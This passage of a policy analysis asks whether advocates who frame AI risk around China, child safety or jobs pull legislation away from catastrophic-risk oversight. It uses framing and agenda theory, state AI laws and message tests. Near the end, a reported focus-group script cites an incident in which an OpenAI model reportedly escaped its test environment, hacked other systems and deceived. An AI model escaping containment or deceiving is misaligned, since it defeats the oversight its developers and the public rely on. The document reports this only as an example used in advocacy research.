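# Does framing AI risk for partisan appeal pull policy away from catastrophic risk?

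## The claim and how to test it

AI safety is a research field, and now also a political movement, that aims to keep advanced AI from causing harm on a very large scale. Many of its members worry most that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. That worry wins few votes, so advocates who want a bill passed often argue instead that the United States has to stay ahead of China, that chatbots are hurting children, or that software is about to take people's jobs. Legislators sometimes respond, and the result may be a rule on chip exports, a requirement that companies check their users' ages, or a training program for unemployed people. None of these, on its face, requires a company to find out whether its most powerful model is dangerous.

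People in the movement disagree about whether to count such laws as progress. Some think a popular argument brings in allies who will later support stricter rules. Others think the popular argument ends up determining what the law covers, and that catastrophic risk gets left out.

### What the advocates are worried about

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk that it causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. This could come from misuse, such as someone using a model's help to build a biological weapon, or from AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compares a policy that covers only misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane itself. Alignment, the engineering work that addresses the second danger, means making an AI system's aims match what people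 want from it.

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a Palladium essay by a critic of the movement, lists the premises behind the fear of losing control. The first is that machines far more intelligent than people are possible and practical to build. Such a machine would supposedly be close to all-powerful from a human point of view, and unfriendly to humanity unless engineers did something very difficult to align it. The remaining premises are that current methods can produce it and that today's chatbots are a major step towards it. A reader can doubt any of these and still ask whether the laws that follow from the advocates' efforts do what the advocates intended.

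Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier oversight means legal duties or powers that apply to the companies developing these models. A law might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents to a government office, or admit outside auditors. A stronger law would let an agency block a model's release.

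### What a frame does

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that picks out a problem, its cause and a fitting remedy. The definition comes from *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993), which also includes a moral judgement. In Entman's example, American news coverage during the cold war presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

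Frames also work by omission. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the first program as saving 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble. When they described the same program as letting 400 people die, 22 percent preferred it.

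In that experiment the options stayed the same and only the wording changed. The frames in AI policy are more consequential, because a change of frame can change which options people think of at all:

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | AI kills on a mass scale or escapes human control | Developers who build systems they cannot control; people who misuse them | Frontier oversight |
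| Competition with China | A rival state overtakes the United States in AI | Sales of advanced chips abroad | Export controls |
| Child protection | Chatbots harm minors | Companies that let minors use them freely | Age checks |
| Jobs | Workers lose their livelihoods | Employers who replace staff with software | Worker programs, limits on automation |

The last three are broadening frames when an advocate picks them to win support from people the original concern does not move. Advocates have a clear reason to pick them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported research in which the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. The research came from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. Opponents have also noticed the change of message. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a pro-industry commentary, warns readers to expect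 a flood of messages on whichever themes test well.

A broader appeal can keep the original concern. The Inquirer also describes a declaration of AI policy priorities endorsed by Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. One of its headings is "Keeping Humans In Charge", which is close to the fear of losing control. Other frames lean toward one party. According to the forum essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, "regulate tech companies" sounds left and "beat China" sounds right.

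### The claim of drift

In this dispute, drift means that enacted policy moves away from the concern that first prompted advocates to act. The AI policy commentator Anton Leicht gives the fullest account of it in his September 2025 essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argues that it is hard to rally a crowd around complicated arguments about loss of control, so a popular movement would have to draw on feelings people already have about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Movements then hold together by pursuing fixed demands and counting their wins. This is difficult for AI safety because its useful demands change with the technology, and a fall in extinction risk is invisible, whereas a road safety campaigner can point to the number of deaths. The easier causes therefore take over, and politicians can satisfy the movement with laws that answer "people want AI regulation"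 but do little for safety.

Leicht criticises the broad movement but does not object to every use of a popular issue. In the same essay, Leicht recommends narrow groups that speak for one constituency, and praises Encode, a youth advocacy organisation, for its work on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

The reply appears in Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which quotes both camps. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whoever turns up with organised voters will shape the result. McCoy calls harms to do with jobs, surveillance and children the "symptoms" and unaccountable corporate power the disease. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of campaign messages, likewise predicts that mobilising people around everyday harms will create "policy demand" for structural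 measures against AI risk. Leicht and these writers agree about what moves the public but disagree about what legislators do next, which a survey of voters cannot settle.

Political scientists already use the word "drift" for something else. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used it for cases where a policy's rules stay essentially the same but changing circumstances alter what it achieves. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give the American minimum wage as an example. Congress did not index it to inflation, so it loses value every year that Congress does nothing. The drift that worries Leicht requires legislators to act, but on a different subject. In Hacker's scheme it looks more like layering, in which reformers add a new policy and leave the old arrangements in place.

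AI law could also undergo policy drift in Hacker's sense. Leicht mentions the idea of imposing duties on developers who use more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, and thinks a movement built around that number would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. A statute containing such a number could cover the wrong models within a few years even if its text stayed the same.

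Hacker criticized scholars who looked only at enacted changes for treating the defeat of American health care reform in the early 1990s as a "nonevent", although it mattered enormously. Anyone who judges AI policy only by the laws that passed makes the same mistake. According to *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies*, even the established literature leaves it unclear whether drift is a political strategy or a sequence that no one intended. Drift in Leicht's sense could easily be unintended, since each advocate and each legislator may act sensibly at every step.

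Ordinary compromise also differs from drift. If advocates ask for compulsory audits of frontier models and get voluntary ones, a higher threshold, or smaller fines, they have got less than they wanted, but the law still addresses the danger they started from. If they ask for audits and get age checks instead, that is a possible case of drift. If they support age checks in return for votes for audits, the case falls in between, and whether it counts as drift depends on whether they get those votes.

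### Five premises

Stated loosely, the claim of drift is easy to believe and hard to check. It contains five separate premises:

1. Advocates chose the frame for its appeal.
2. The frame led legislators to the policy instrument they adopted.
3. That instrument does little against catastrophic risk.
4. Without the frame, something better would have passed.
5. Passing the instrument made later action against catastrophic risk harder.

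Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. The premise about appeal fails when the advocates mean what they say, or when someone else introduced the argument. Leicht's *The Real Sycophancy Problem* describes how AI policy organisations rushed to add lines about beating China to their proposals after Trump's re-election. Leicht considers many of these a transparent stretch but grants that others were a genuine fit. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* counts safety researchers, China hawks and protectionists among the supporters of chip controls, each for their own reasons. If the hawks would have got the rule anyway, the safety advocates' choice of words does very little to explain it.

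A frame also doesn't reliably determine which policy is chosen. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Leicht describes a case that complicates the drift claim. The Trump administration used the language of winning the AI race to justify scrapping the Biden-era diffusion framework, which had limited exports of computing power, and so to allow large exports to the Middle East. Advocates had spent months helping to make that language respectable, and most of them opposed the decision. If the same frame can support both tighter and looser controls, something else decided between them. The episode does show another drawback of borrowing a slogan, which is that other people can use it too.

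How much an instrument reduces catastrophic risk depends on the mechanism. Silicon Ranch argues that chip controls reduce existential risk because they keep powerful AI in fewer hands. Even if that is right, the controls may address only part of the danger. In the Center for AI Policy's terms, they are a check on pilots, meaning the people who control the AI, and do nothing about a model that malfunctions under a permitted owner.

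The premise that something better would have passed is the hardest to establish, since it concerns a law that does not exist. Galvin and Hacker (2020) describe a similar problem in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, where campaigners who want voters to care about a failure to update a law have to make complex and contestable claims about what updating it would have achieved. In the AI debate, McCoy's view implies that the safety movement gets nothing without popular allies, while Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, holds that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, and that policy organisations wrongly behave as if persuasion were the obstacle. If Alfour is right, few people have tried the plain argument about extinction risk, and nobody knows that it would fail. Both are campaigners defending their own strategy, which is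 a reason to look for evidence from actual bills.

Passing one law can make later action harder, most concretely through preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Hacker describes a little-noticed clause in a 1974 American law on employee benefits that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Companies rushed to set up such plans and then needed only to stop Congress from revising the clause, which frustrated state efforts to extend health coverage for decades. A federal AI law on a popular subject could contain a similar clause. Less directly, legislators might pass an age-check law and feel they have dealt with AI. But laws can also make later action easier. Galvin and Hacker summarise research in which some policies created organised supporters and reshaped government agencies, while others bred opposition. An export rule, for example,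 might leave behind officials who understand AI chips.

### Carried, displaced or added alongside

A law passed under a broadening frame can relate to the original concern in three ways. It carries the concern if it reduces catastrophic risk through an identifiable mechanism. It displaces the concern if it uses up attention, votes or time that a measure against catastrophic risk would have had. If it does neither, it is merely added alongside the concern, leaving catastrophic risk about the same and taking nothing from advocates that they would otherwise have got.

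The premises distinguish three outcomes. A policy carries the concern about catastrophic risk if it helps reduce that risk. A policy that does little to reduce it displaces the concern only if something better would otherwise have passed, or if the policy made later action harder. Otherwise, it sits alongside the concern. Blaming the framing for displacement also requires the first two premises, since a law can crowd out frontier oversight for reasons unrelated to how safety advocates talked. The categories can overlap, because a law that reduces catastrophic risk slightly may have taken the place of one that would have reduced it much more. Such a law both carries and displaces the concern.

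None of this measures a law's overall worth. An age check that does nothing about catastrophic risk may still protect children, and many people care more about that. Some people also think the displacement runs the other way. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that some people in AI policy regarded talk of speculative catastrophe as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing algorithms. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Brian J. Chen warns people concerned with real-world harms against adopting the "AI safety" label at all.

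### Four questions for each case

Deciding among the outcomes takes four questions about each law.

A test of the claim should look at the enacted text, which shows who has to do what, for which models, and who can punish them for failing. Press releases and floor speeches are poor guides, because sponsors describe a bill in whatever terms will help it pass. The text sometimes contains more than the bill's framing suggests.

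How does the policy affect catastrophic risk? An answer has to connect the legal duty to a particular danger. For example, "It makes a developer report dangerous behaviour to an agency that can act on the report" describes a mechanism, while "It regulates AI companies" is too vague to count as one.

Testing the claim requires asking what legislators would have enacted had nobody used the broader frame. Direct evidence is rare, but useful indirect evidence includes an earlier draft with oversight provisions that a committee removed, a rival bill that had the votes, or a neighbouring state that debated the same subject in different terms. If no rival measure had any prospect of passing, there is little basis for claiming that the broader frame displaced one.

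It also matters what happened after a law passed. Legislators may have strengthened it, repealed it, or treated the subject as closed, and a preemption clause may have stopped states from going further. For example, a state might pass an age-check law for chatbots that also requires developers to report serious incidents of any kind. The reporting duty gives the law a modest mechanism for addressing catastrophic risk. If a frontier oversight bill had already died in committee before the age-check bill appeared, the alternative was probably no law, and the age-check law advanced the concern about catastrophic risk a little. If the sponsors instead dropped a live oversight bill to make room, the same law displaced that concern. Most AI laws are too recent to show long-term effects, but climate policy and the control of nuclear testing offer longer records.

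## What theories of policymaking predict

The claim that partisan framing pulls policy away from catastrophic risk assumes that how advocates describe a problem affects what legislators write into law. Political scientists have studied this link since the 1950s, mostly in fields such as nuclear power and crime, and broadly agree that it exists. Their theories differ on what happens after a popular law passes. Some imply that it removes the chance to pass a stricter one, while others imply that it makes a stricter one easier to pass.

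### How a definition leads to a remedy

People who expect to lose a private argument often try to bring in outsiders, and their opponents have a reason to keep the argument small. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, described how a fight between two people changes as soon as a third joins it, whatever the third person does. The same applies when a few safety researchers argue with a few companies about testing. A broadening frame invites in outsiders such as parents, trade unions and China hawks.

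People who join a political fight bring their own ideas of what it is about. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power" because it determines which conflict people will have. For example, legislators who are deciding how strict age checks should be are no longer deciding whether to require audits.

Newcomers also want to know who is to blame. The political scientist Deborah Stone sorted the stories people tell about causes into four kinds, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. An accident, such as a hurricane, is nobody's fault. An intentional cause is a person or group that knowingly did harm. Mechanical causes work through things that people set up to act without further direction, and inadvertent ones are unforeseen results of deliberate actions. Stone argued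 that the choice of story determines who is held responsible, and so who pays for the remedy.

Loss of control of AI is mostly a story about inadvertent harm, since the developers want a useful product and get a dangerous one. The story about China is about intentional harm, and so is the one about children when campaigners say that companies knew their chatbots were harming minors and carried on. People tend to respond to unforeseen harm with precautions such as testing, and to deliberate harm with bans or penalties.

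These theories don't predict which law a given frame will produce. Rochefort and Cobb (1993), in *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice*, argued that people keep defining a problem after they first raise it, including while they design a program and vote on it. They also thought the concept of problem definition was still immature. Peters, in *The Problem of Policy Problems*, complained that scholars had described policy instruments in much more detail than the problems those instruments address.

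John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* helps explain why remedies don't always fit the problems that prompt them. Kingdon described three mostly separate streams: officials notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections and campaigns. A law becomes possible when an advocate joins all three during a short opening, which Kingdon called a policy window. The proposals often exist before the problem does, because specialists keep a favourite solution ready and attach it to whatever has the public's attention. If that is right, a popular frame can open the window, but what the law contains depends on which proposals are ready. After a scandal about chatbots and teenagers, for example, an age-check law will include a duty to report serious incidents only if somebody has the text ready and a sponsor willing to use it.

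Kingdon's account has trouble explaining why many policy areas stay the same for years, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's explanation is that most issues stay inside a policy subsystem, the group of legislators, agencies, interest groups and experts who regularly handle that area. When one interest dominates a subsystem, it has a policy monopoly, which rests on a policy image, a shared picture of the subject that mixes fact and feeling.

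Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, use civilian nuclear power as an example. A closed group of specialists ran nuclear policy while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The group began to lose control when opponents presented nuclear power as dangerous and environmentally damaging. A new image attracts new participants, and those who lose in one institution can take their case to another, for instance from Congress to a state legislature. Baumgartner and Jones call these institutions venues. The choice of venue affects the remedy because each venue has its own language, participants and limits. For example, a trade agency can restrict exports, so if asked to deal with AI it will probably look for a solution of that kind.

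### From frame to instrument in Illinois

The Illinois legislature dealt with AI in hiring twice, framed differently each time. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reconstructs both rounds from committee records, speeches and votes.

In 2019 the bill's supporters presented employers' use of software to judge recorded interviews as a problem of privacy and transparency, since applicants might not know about it. The House Labor and Commerce committee passed the bill with no debate. On the floor, Representative Williams, a Democrat, stressed that the bill only required notice, which both parties could support. A Republican colleague agreed that it was a good personal protection bill. The resulting law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent.

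In 2021 legislators returned to the subject, this time to address racial bias, and the Cyber Security and Data Analytics committee debated it. The amendment required businesses that let AI alone decide who got an in-person interview to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to the state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity. The new frame therefore came with a different committee, a role for an agency and a different policy instrument. A small bloc of Republicans in each chamber also opposed the amendment, even though the reporting duty had no enforcement provisions.

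The sequence fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the frame produced the instrument. Sponsors who wanted demographic data may have chosen the bias frame to justify collecting it. The instrument also only loosely fitted the problem, since the amendment gives the department no power to stop lopsided hiring it learns about. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notification alone might fail to address discrimination and still give employers cover to use the software.

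### Shopping for a friendly policy area

Jacobson and colleagues compared Illinois with three other state laws: Idaho's 2019 law on software that scores defendants before trial, Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing, and Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition. They wanted to know what turns an AI bill into a fight between the parties, and they identified four possible triggers:

- competing definitions of the problem;
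- the choice of policy tool;
- the people and groups who take part;
- the policy subsystem in which the issue is placed.

AI did not clearly belong to any one policy area in these legislatures, so an advocate could present the same software as a matter of criminal justice, education, labour or government use of technology, and could pick whichever area had the fewest opponents. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. Unlike venue shopping, in which advocates choose which institution will decide, subsystem shopping lets them choose what subject the institution's members think they are deciding about.

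A bill in Idaho is an example of the trade this can involve. The original bill required proof that the scoring tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that there was racial bias, and a witness for the state's defence lawyers called the danger theoretical compared with the real unfairness of cash bail. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, shifted to arguing that the public must at least be able to see inside the "black box". The bill narrowly passed committee. Chaney then agreed to amend it, and the legislature unanimously passed a version that dropped the bias requirement but kept a right of public inspection with no exception for trade secrets.

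The transparency frame left advocates with a weaker duty, but they probably could not have had the stronger one. The bill barely got out of committee and had poor prospects in its original form, so the likely alternative was no law. Someone who cared only about bias could still call the change displacement, though public documents give outside researchers a way to look for bias.

The two Colorado laws cast some doubt on the idea that a policy must be weak to win broad support. The insurance law asked companies to test their own systems and report the results, without enforcement. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. The facial recognition law went further by pausing new purchases of the technology by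 police and public schools, yet it won some Republican votes. Six academics testified in its favour, and only two witnesses opposed it. By covering schools as well as police, the sponsors kept the bill out of the usual dispute over criminal justice. Because the two bills differed in subject, witnesses and instrument, nobody can tell how much the subsystem contributed to the difference in support.

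The survey that accompanies these cases is weaker evidence. In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed all 7,355 state legislators, as a follow-up to an earlier email experiment, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, about 2 percent. Of the respondents, 65 percent preferred to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed over how to regulate, with 67 percent of Democrats favouring formal regulation, against 38 percent of Republicans. Democrats made up only a third of the sample, some 43 people, so a few answers could noticeably change their percentages. Those who replied are also likely to be more interested in AI policy than those who did not.

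The findings are also limited by their timing and subject. The replies came in almost a year before ChatGPT's release, and no question covered mass death or loss of human control. The case studies cover only laws that passed between 2019 and 2022, so they leave out failed bills, where a displaced measure would be found. Jacobson and colleagues themselves think the period of easy agreement is ending, as developers coordinate their lobbying more and AI becomes tied to issues that already divide the parties.

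Advocates of frontier oversight also start further from existing subsystems than the sponsors of these laws did. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), an interviewer asked the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi whether legislators saw AI as a massive risk. Parinandi, whose research covered 181 state AI bills, thought they were treating it as "a fairly normal policy problem". Hiring software clearly falls under labour policy, but no established policy area clearly covers a model that might escape control. The nearest is probably national security, which tends towards secrecy and focuses on foreign rivals.

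Research on Germany cited by Jacobson and colleagues shows how unsettled the choice of remedy can be in a new policy field. It covers what politicians, interest groups, experts and officials said about AI between November 2017 and November 2019, in a sample of 281 newspaper articles, 356 interventions in parliament and 818 comments to a government consultation. Many of the same issues came up in all three, especially technology, commerce and education, but people favoured different policy instruments. Regulation and action by private bodies were most prominent in the newspapers, while members of parliament talked mostly about investment and about information and education. Regulation became more prominent in both newspapers and parliament after the government adopted its national AI strategy in late 2018. What people say about policy may not become law, and two years is a short period, but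 the pattern suggests that both advocates and their opponents can influence the choice of remedy more easily before a field settles.

### Why a popular law might crowd out oversight

Governments can attend to only so much at once. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argued that attention to one problem almost always uses up scarce space on the agenda. A warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may lead to nothing in a crowded one, even if no one decided it was unimportant. If legislators spend the time they have for AI on chatbots and children, frontier oversight can fail simply because no one holds a hearing on it.

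Schattschneider described the same danger from the advocate's side. He argued that the greatest hazard to any cause, worse than direct opposition, was a "flank attack" by bigger, irrelevant conflicts competing for the public's attention and loyalty. His leading example of a dominant conflict was nationalism, which he thought shaped the development of all the others. This suggests that advocates who plan to use the argument about China only temporarily may struggle to return the debate to catastrophic risk.

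Yet some conflicts reinforce each other. Schattschneider quoted the sociologist E. A. Ross, who held that conflicts interfere with one another unless they divide people along the same lines. Child protection divides parents from AI companies, much as frontier oversight divides the public from those companies, but competition with China puts American companies and the American public on the same side. By Ross's reasoning, the China frame should be more likely than the child protection frame to displace concern about catastrophic risk.

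Attention is scarcer in some parts of government than in others. Baumgartner and colleagues distinguish parallel processing, in which many subsystems work on separate issues at the same time, from serial processing, in which Congress or the president takes up one or a few prominent issues at a time. A labour committee working on hiring software takes little attention from a security committee working on biological weapons. One bill is likely to crowd out the other when both need floor time in the same chamber or the backing of the same leaders.

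Murray Edelman offered a different reason to expect displacement in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that many regulatory laws mainly reassure a worried, unorganised public, while organised interests keep the material benefits. Once the law has passed, people stop watching and the regulated companies settle matters quietly with the agency. A law on companion chatbots could calm voters about AI in general. But the argument also applies to a direct frame, because a frontier oversight law that nobody enforces would reassure the public just as well.

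The change can also take place inside the movement. In a 1986 article on how movements recruit, the sociologist David Snow and colleagues described several ways organisers align their frame with the views of possible supporters. In frame extension, they widen it to include interests that matter to recruits but were marginal to the movement. In frame transformation, people replace their old understanding of their situation with a new one. The article was about movements changing their recruits' outlook, but supporters could also change the movement's outlook. Suppose a safety organisation campaigns for five years on chatbots and children. Its new members joined because of the children, its donors judge it by its work on age-check laws, and its staff may come to regard those laws as the organisation's purpose.

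### Why a popular law might open the way

Political scientists call a law's effect on later politics "policy feedback", and the research that Galvin and Hacker summarised is about this effect. The standard example is Social Security, which gave older Americans an income to protect and a reason to organise.

Baumgartner and colleagues describe how new agencies and rules often outlast the public interest that created them. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to specialists. An AI law passed to protect children could similarly leave a state with an office that receives incident reports. This persistence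 is a problem if a new institution has the wrong mandate, because its staff will defend that too.

Layering, in Hacker's sense of adding a new policy beside existing arrangements, can build on such a foothold. Illinois required notice in 2019 and added a reporting requirement by amendment in 2021, so a mild first law did not prevent a stronger second one. Both laws dealt with hiring, however. It is harder to say whether a child-protection law would help a later law on loss of control, because the later law would have to cover a different subject as well as impose stricter duties.

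Coalitions can also form among people who want the same law for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called these coalitions "bootleggers and Baptists", because bans on Sunday liquor sales brought bootleggers more business and served Baptists' moral aims. Idaho's transparency law had a similar coalition. Software that helps judges release defendants without cash bail threatens bail insurers, and Jacobson and colleagues found that the director of their trade association was central to drafting and amending the law. Such allies bring money, experience and access to legislators. They also leave when their own interest is satisfied, and a bail insurer has no reason to support a law on frontier models.

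Even under the theory of limited attention, displaced concerns may return. Jones and Baumgartner argued that errors accumulate when problems are neglected, until policy changes abruptly to catch up. But such a change usually requires either a shift in how people generally understand the problem or a strong outside signal, and for catastrophic risk the strongest possible signal would be the catastrophe.

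### What would tell the two predictions apart

The passage of a popular AI law cannot settle the matter, since both sets of theories expect it to pass. Its supporters may not agree about what they have passed, either. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that Democrats may vote for a light rule as a steppingstone to a stronger one, while Republicans vote for it because it burdens business little and implicitly endorses the use of AI. They describe the result as a possible "pseudo-consensus". The evidence that matters comes in later years:

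| What to look at | If the law displaced oversight | If the law gave a foothold |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators who backed it | They treat AI as dealt with | They sponsor or support frontier oversight |
| Hearings and bills on frontier models | Fewer than in similar states without the law | More than in similar states without the law |
| The agency in charge | Few staff, little enforcement | Staff who use their powers and ask for more |
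| Allies who joined for other reasons | They leave when oversight comes up | Some of them stay |

The comparison with similar states is essential because public concern about AI can rise everywhere at once. Oversight bills would then become more common after a state passes an age-check law, whether or not the law contributed to the increase. The cleanest test would compare states that narrowly passed a popular law with states that narrowly rejected one. Even that test would not measure the effect of a federal law that overrides state laws.

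### A worked comparison

Some invented numbers show how much depends on these later years. Suppose advocates count catastrophic risk in units and can afford one campaign. Under the direct frame they ask for compulsory audits of frontier models, which have a 5 percent chance of passing and would remove 20 units of risk. Under the broad frame they ask for a child-protection law that also obliges developers to report serious incidents of every kind. It has a 60 percent chance and would remove 3 units. They judge each campaign by

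(chance of passage × risk reduced) + effect on later action.

Without the last term, the direct campaign is worth 1.0 and the broad one 1.8. Now suppose legislators will vote some years later on another frontier oversight bill, also worth 20 units, which has a 15 percent chance of passing if nothing changes. If the broad law passes, it may change that chance.

| Campaign (all numbers invented) | First law | Effect on later action | Total |
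|---|---|---|---|
| Direct frame | 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Broad frame, later chance stays at 15% | 0.60 × 3 = 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Broad frame, later chance falls to 5% | 0.60 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.60 × (−0.10) × 20 = −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Broad frame, later chance rises to 20% | 0.60 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.60 × 0.05 × 20 = +0.6 | 2.4 |

The broad campaign is nearly twice as good as the direct one if its success leaves the later bill's chance at 15 percent, but clearly worse if its success cuts that chance to 5 percent. The two campaigns tie if the chance falls to a little over 8 percent. Which campaign is better therefore depends on a change in a future bill's prospects that is too small for any survey of voters to detect.

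The broad law's own content matters as much. If sponsors strip out the reporting duty and leave only an age check, which does nothing about catastrophic risk, the first term falls to zero. The law would then have to raise the later bill's chance of passing by more than 8 percentage points to beat the direct campaign.

A failed direct campaign can also change the later bill's chance of passing. If a failed push for audits taught legislators enough to raise that chance by 5 percentage points, it would add 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.95. The direct campaign's total would then be 1.95, slightly more than that of a broad law that left the later bill's chance unchanged. A badly received campaign could just as easily lower that chance.

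These sums count a unit of risk removed years from now the same as one removed today. If dangerous systems arrive before the later vote, the last term drops out and the broad campaign still leads, 1.8 to 1.0. Two advocates who agree about how legislators behave can therefore choose different frames if one expects such systems in three years and the other in twenty.

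## What message experiments and surveys show

Advocates broaden their message because they expect that warnings about extinction won't interest most people. Several organisations have tested that expectation, and academic researchers have tested a related one, that worry about one danger of AI reduces worry about another. Most of these studies measure what people think or say they would do, but a few measure what people did by counting petition signatures or clicks on an email.

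### Ranking messages against one another

Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues wanted to know which warnings would get Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, keeps people from rating every message highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

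Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied less with wording than those of any other theme. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

These scores show how the 18 messages ranked and how far apart they were, but not how persuasive any of them was. A score of zero means that people picked a message as the best about as often as they picked it as the worst. The mental health messages averaged about zero once the team excluded an unpopular one about a chatbot therapist. Since no comparison group went without messages, the test can't show how many more people would sign something after reading about jobs, or whether any would.

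The results for weapons of mass destruction complicate the advice to avoid talking about catastrophe. That theme got a middling score and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Misuse of AI to build such weapons is already part of catastrophic risk, so that part of the concern has some conservative appeal. Trippenbach's team suspected that worries about global security at the time had raised the score.

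The team's focus groups also make the jobs result look weaker. Participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Better storytelling might also help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a forum post about another message test, reports that the most compelling story had a single identifiable victim, killed or injured by a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. Trippenbach's team, by contrast, concluded that the theme matters more than how it is told. Perhaps both are partly right, since readers can picture the victims of a nerve agent, but loss of control has so far had no victims to picture.

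A British trial gave a different order with the same loser. The Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, who read about various harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who wants advocates to lead with everyday harms, gives the results as an index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Index score |
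|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The best performer scores exactly 100, so the index probably measures the others relative to it, and a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. The American test had no environmental theme, and jobs might not have won if it had included one. The Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had sought money for experiments in both countries, but according to the essay, no representative American study is known to measure what causes people to act.

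Messages about extinction do badly, but the reasons are less certain. Trippenbach's team suggest three: people avoid thoughts of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about events unlike anything in their own lives. The team acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. They also found that Google search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Search data are crude, but this suggests that a story about one child can make people curious about regulating AI.

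### From current harms to future ones

Advocates can also use a popular worry as the opening of a longer argument. The research firm Engagious tried this in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, which lets researchers see which lines win approval. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four steps:

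1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI becomes a threat by itself.
4. Government measures to prevent them.

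The second step was a late addition. In the July round, the script relied on warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face story, which most participants had not heard, and reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect. This is some evidence that conservatives will listen to talk of AI escaping control. They may want an example rather than a technology executive's warning.

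The evidence is thin, though. Engagious does not report the number of participants or name its client, and focus groups are usually small. Its staff changed several things between rounds. They also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The summary reads as advice to a campaign, and a client who wanted support for safety rules would have welcomed this finding.

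In the July round, participants supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Three of the six were forms of frontier oversight: testing by the Department of Energy, a duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The others were tighter chip export controls, the right of states to legislate if Congress does nothing, and a greater say for citizens over data centres. If these groups resemble the wider public at all, voters would accept oversight of frontier models without fearing extinction, and drift towards other policies would need some cause other than voters' objections.

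### Whether one worry crowds out another

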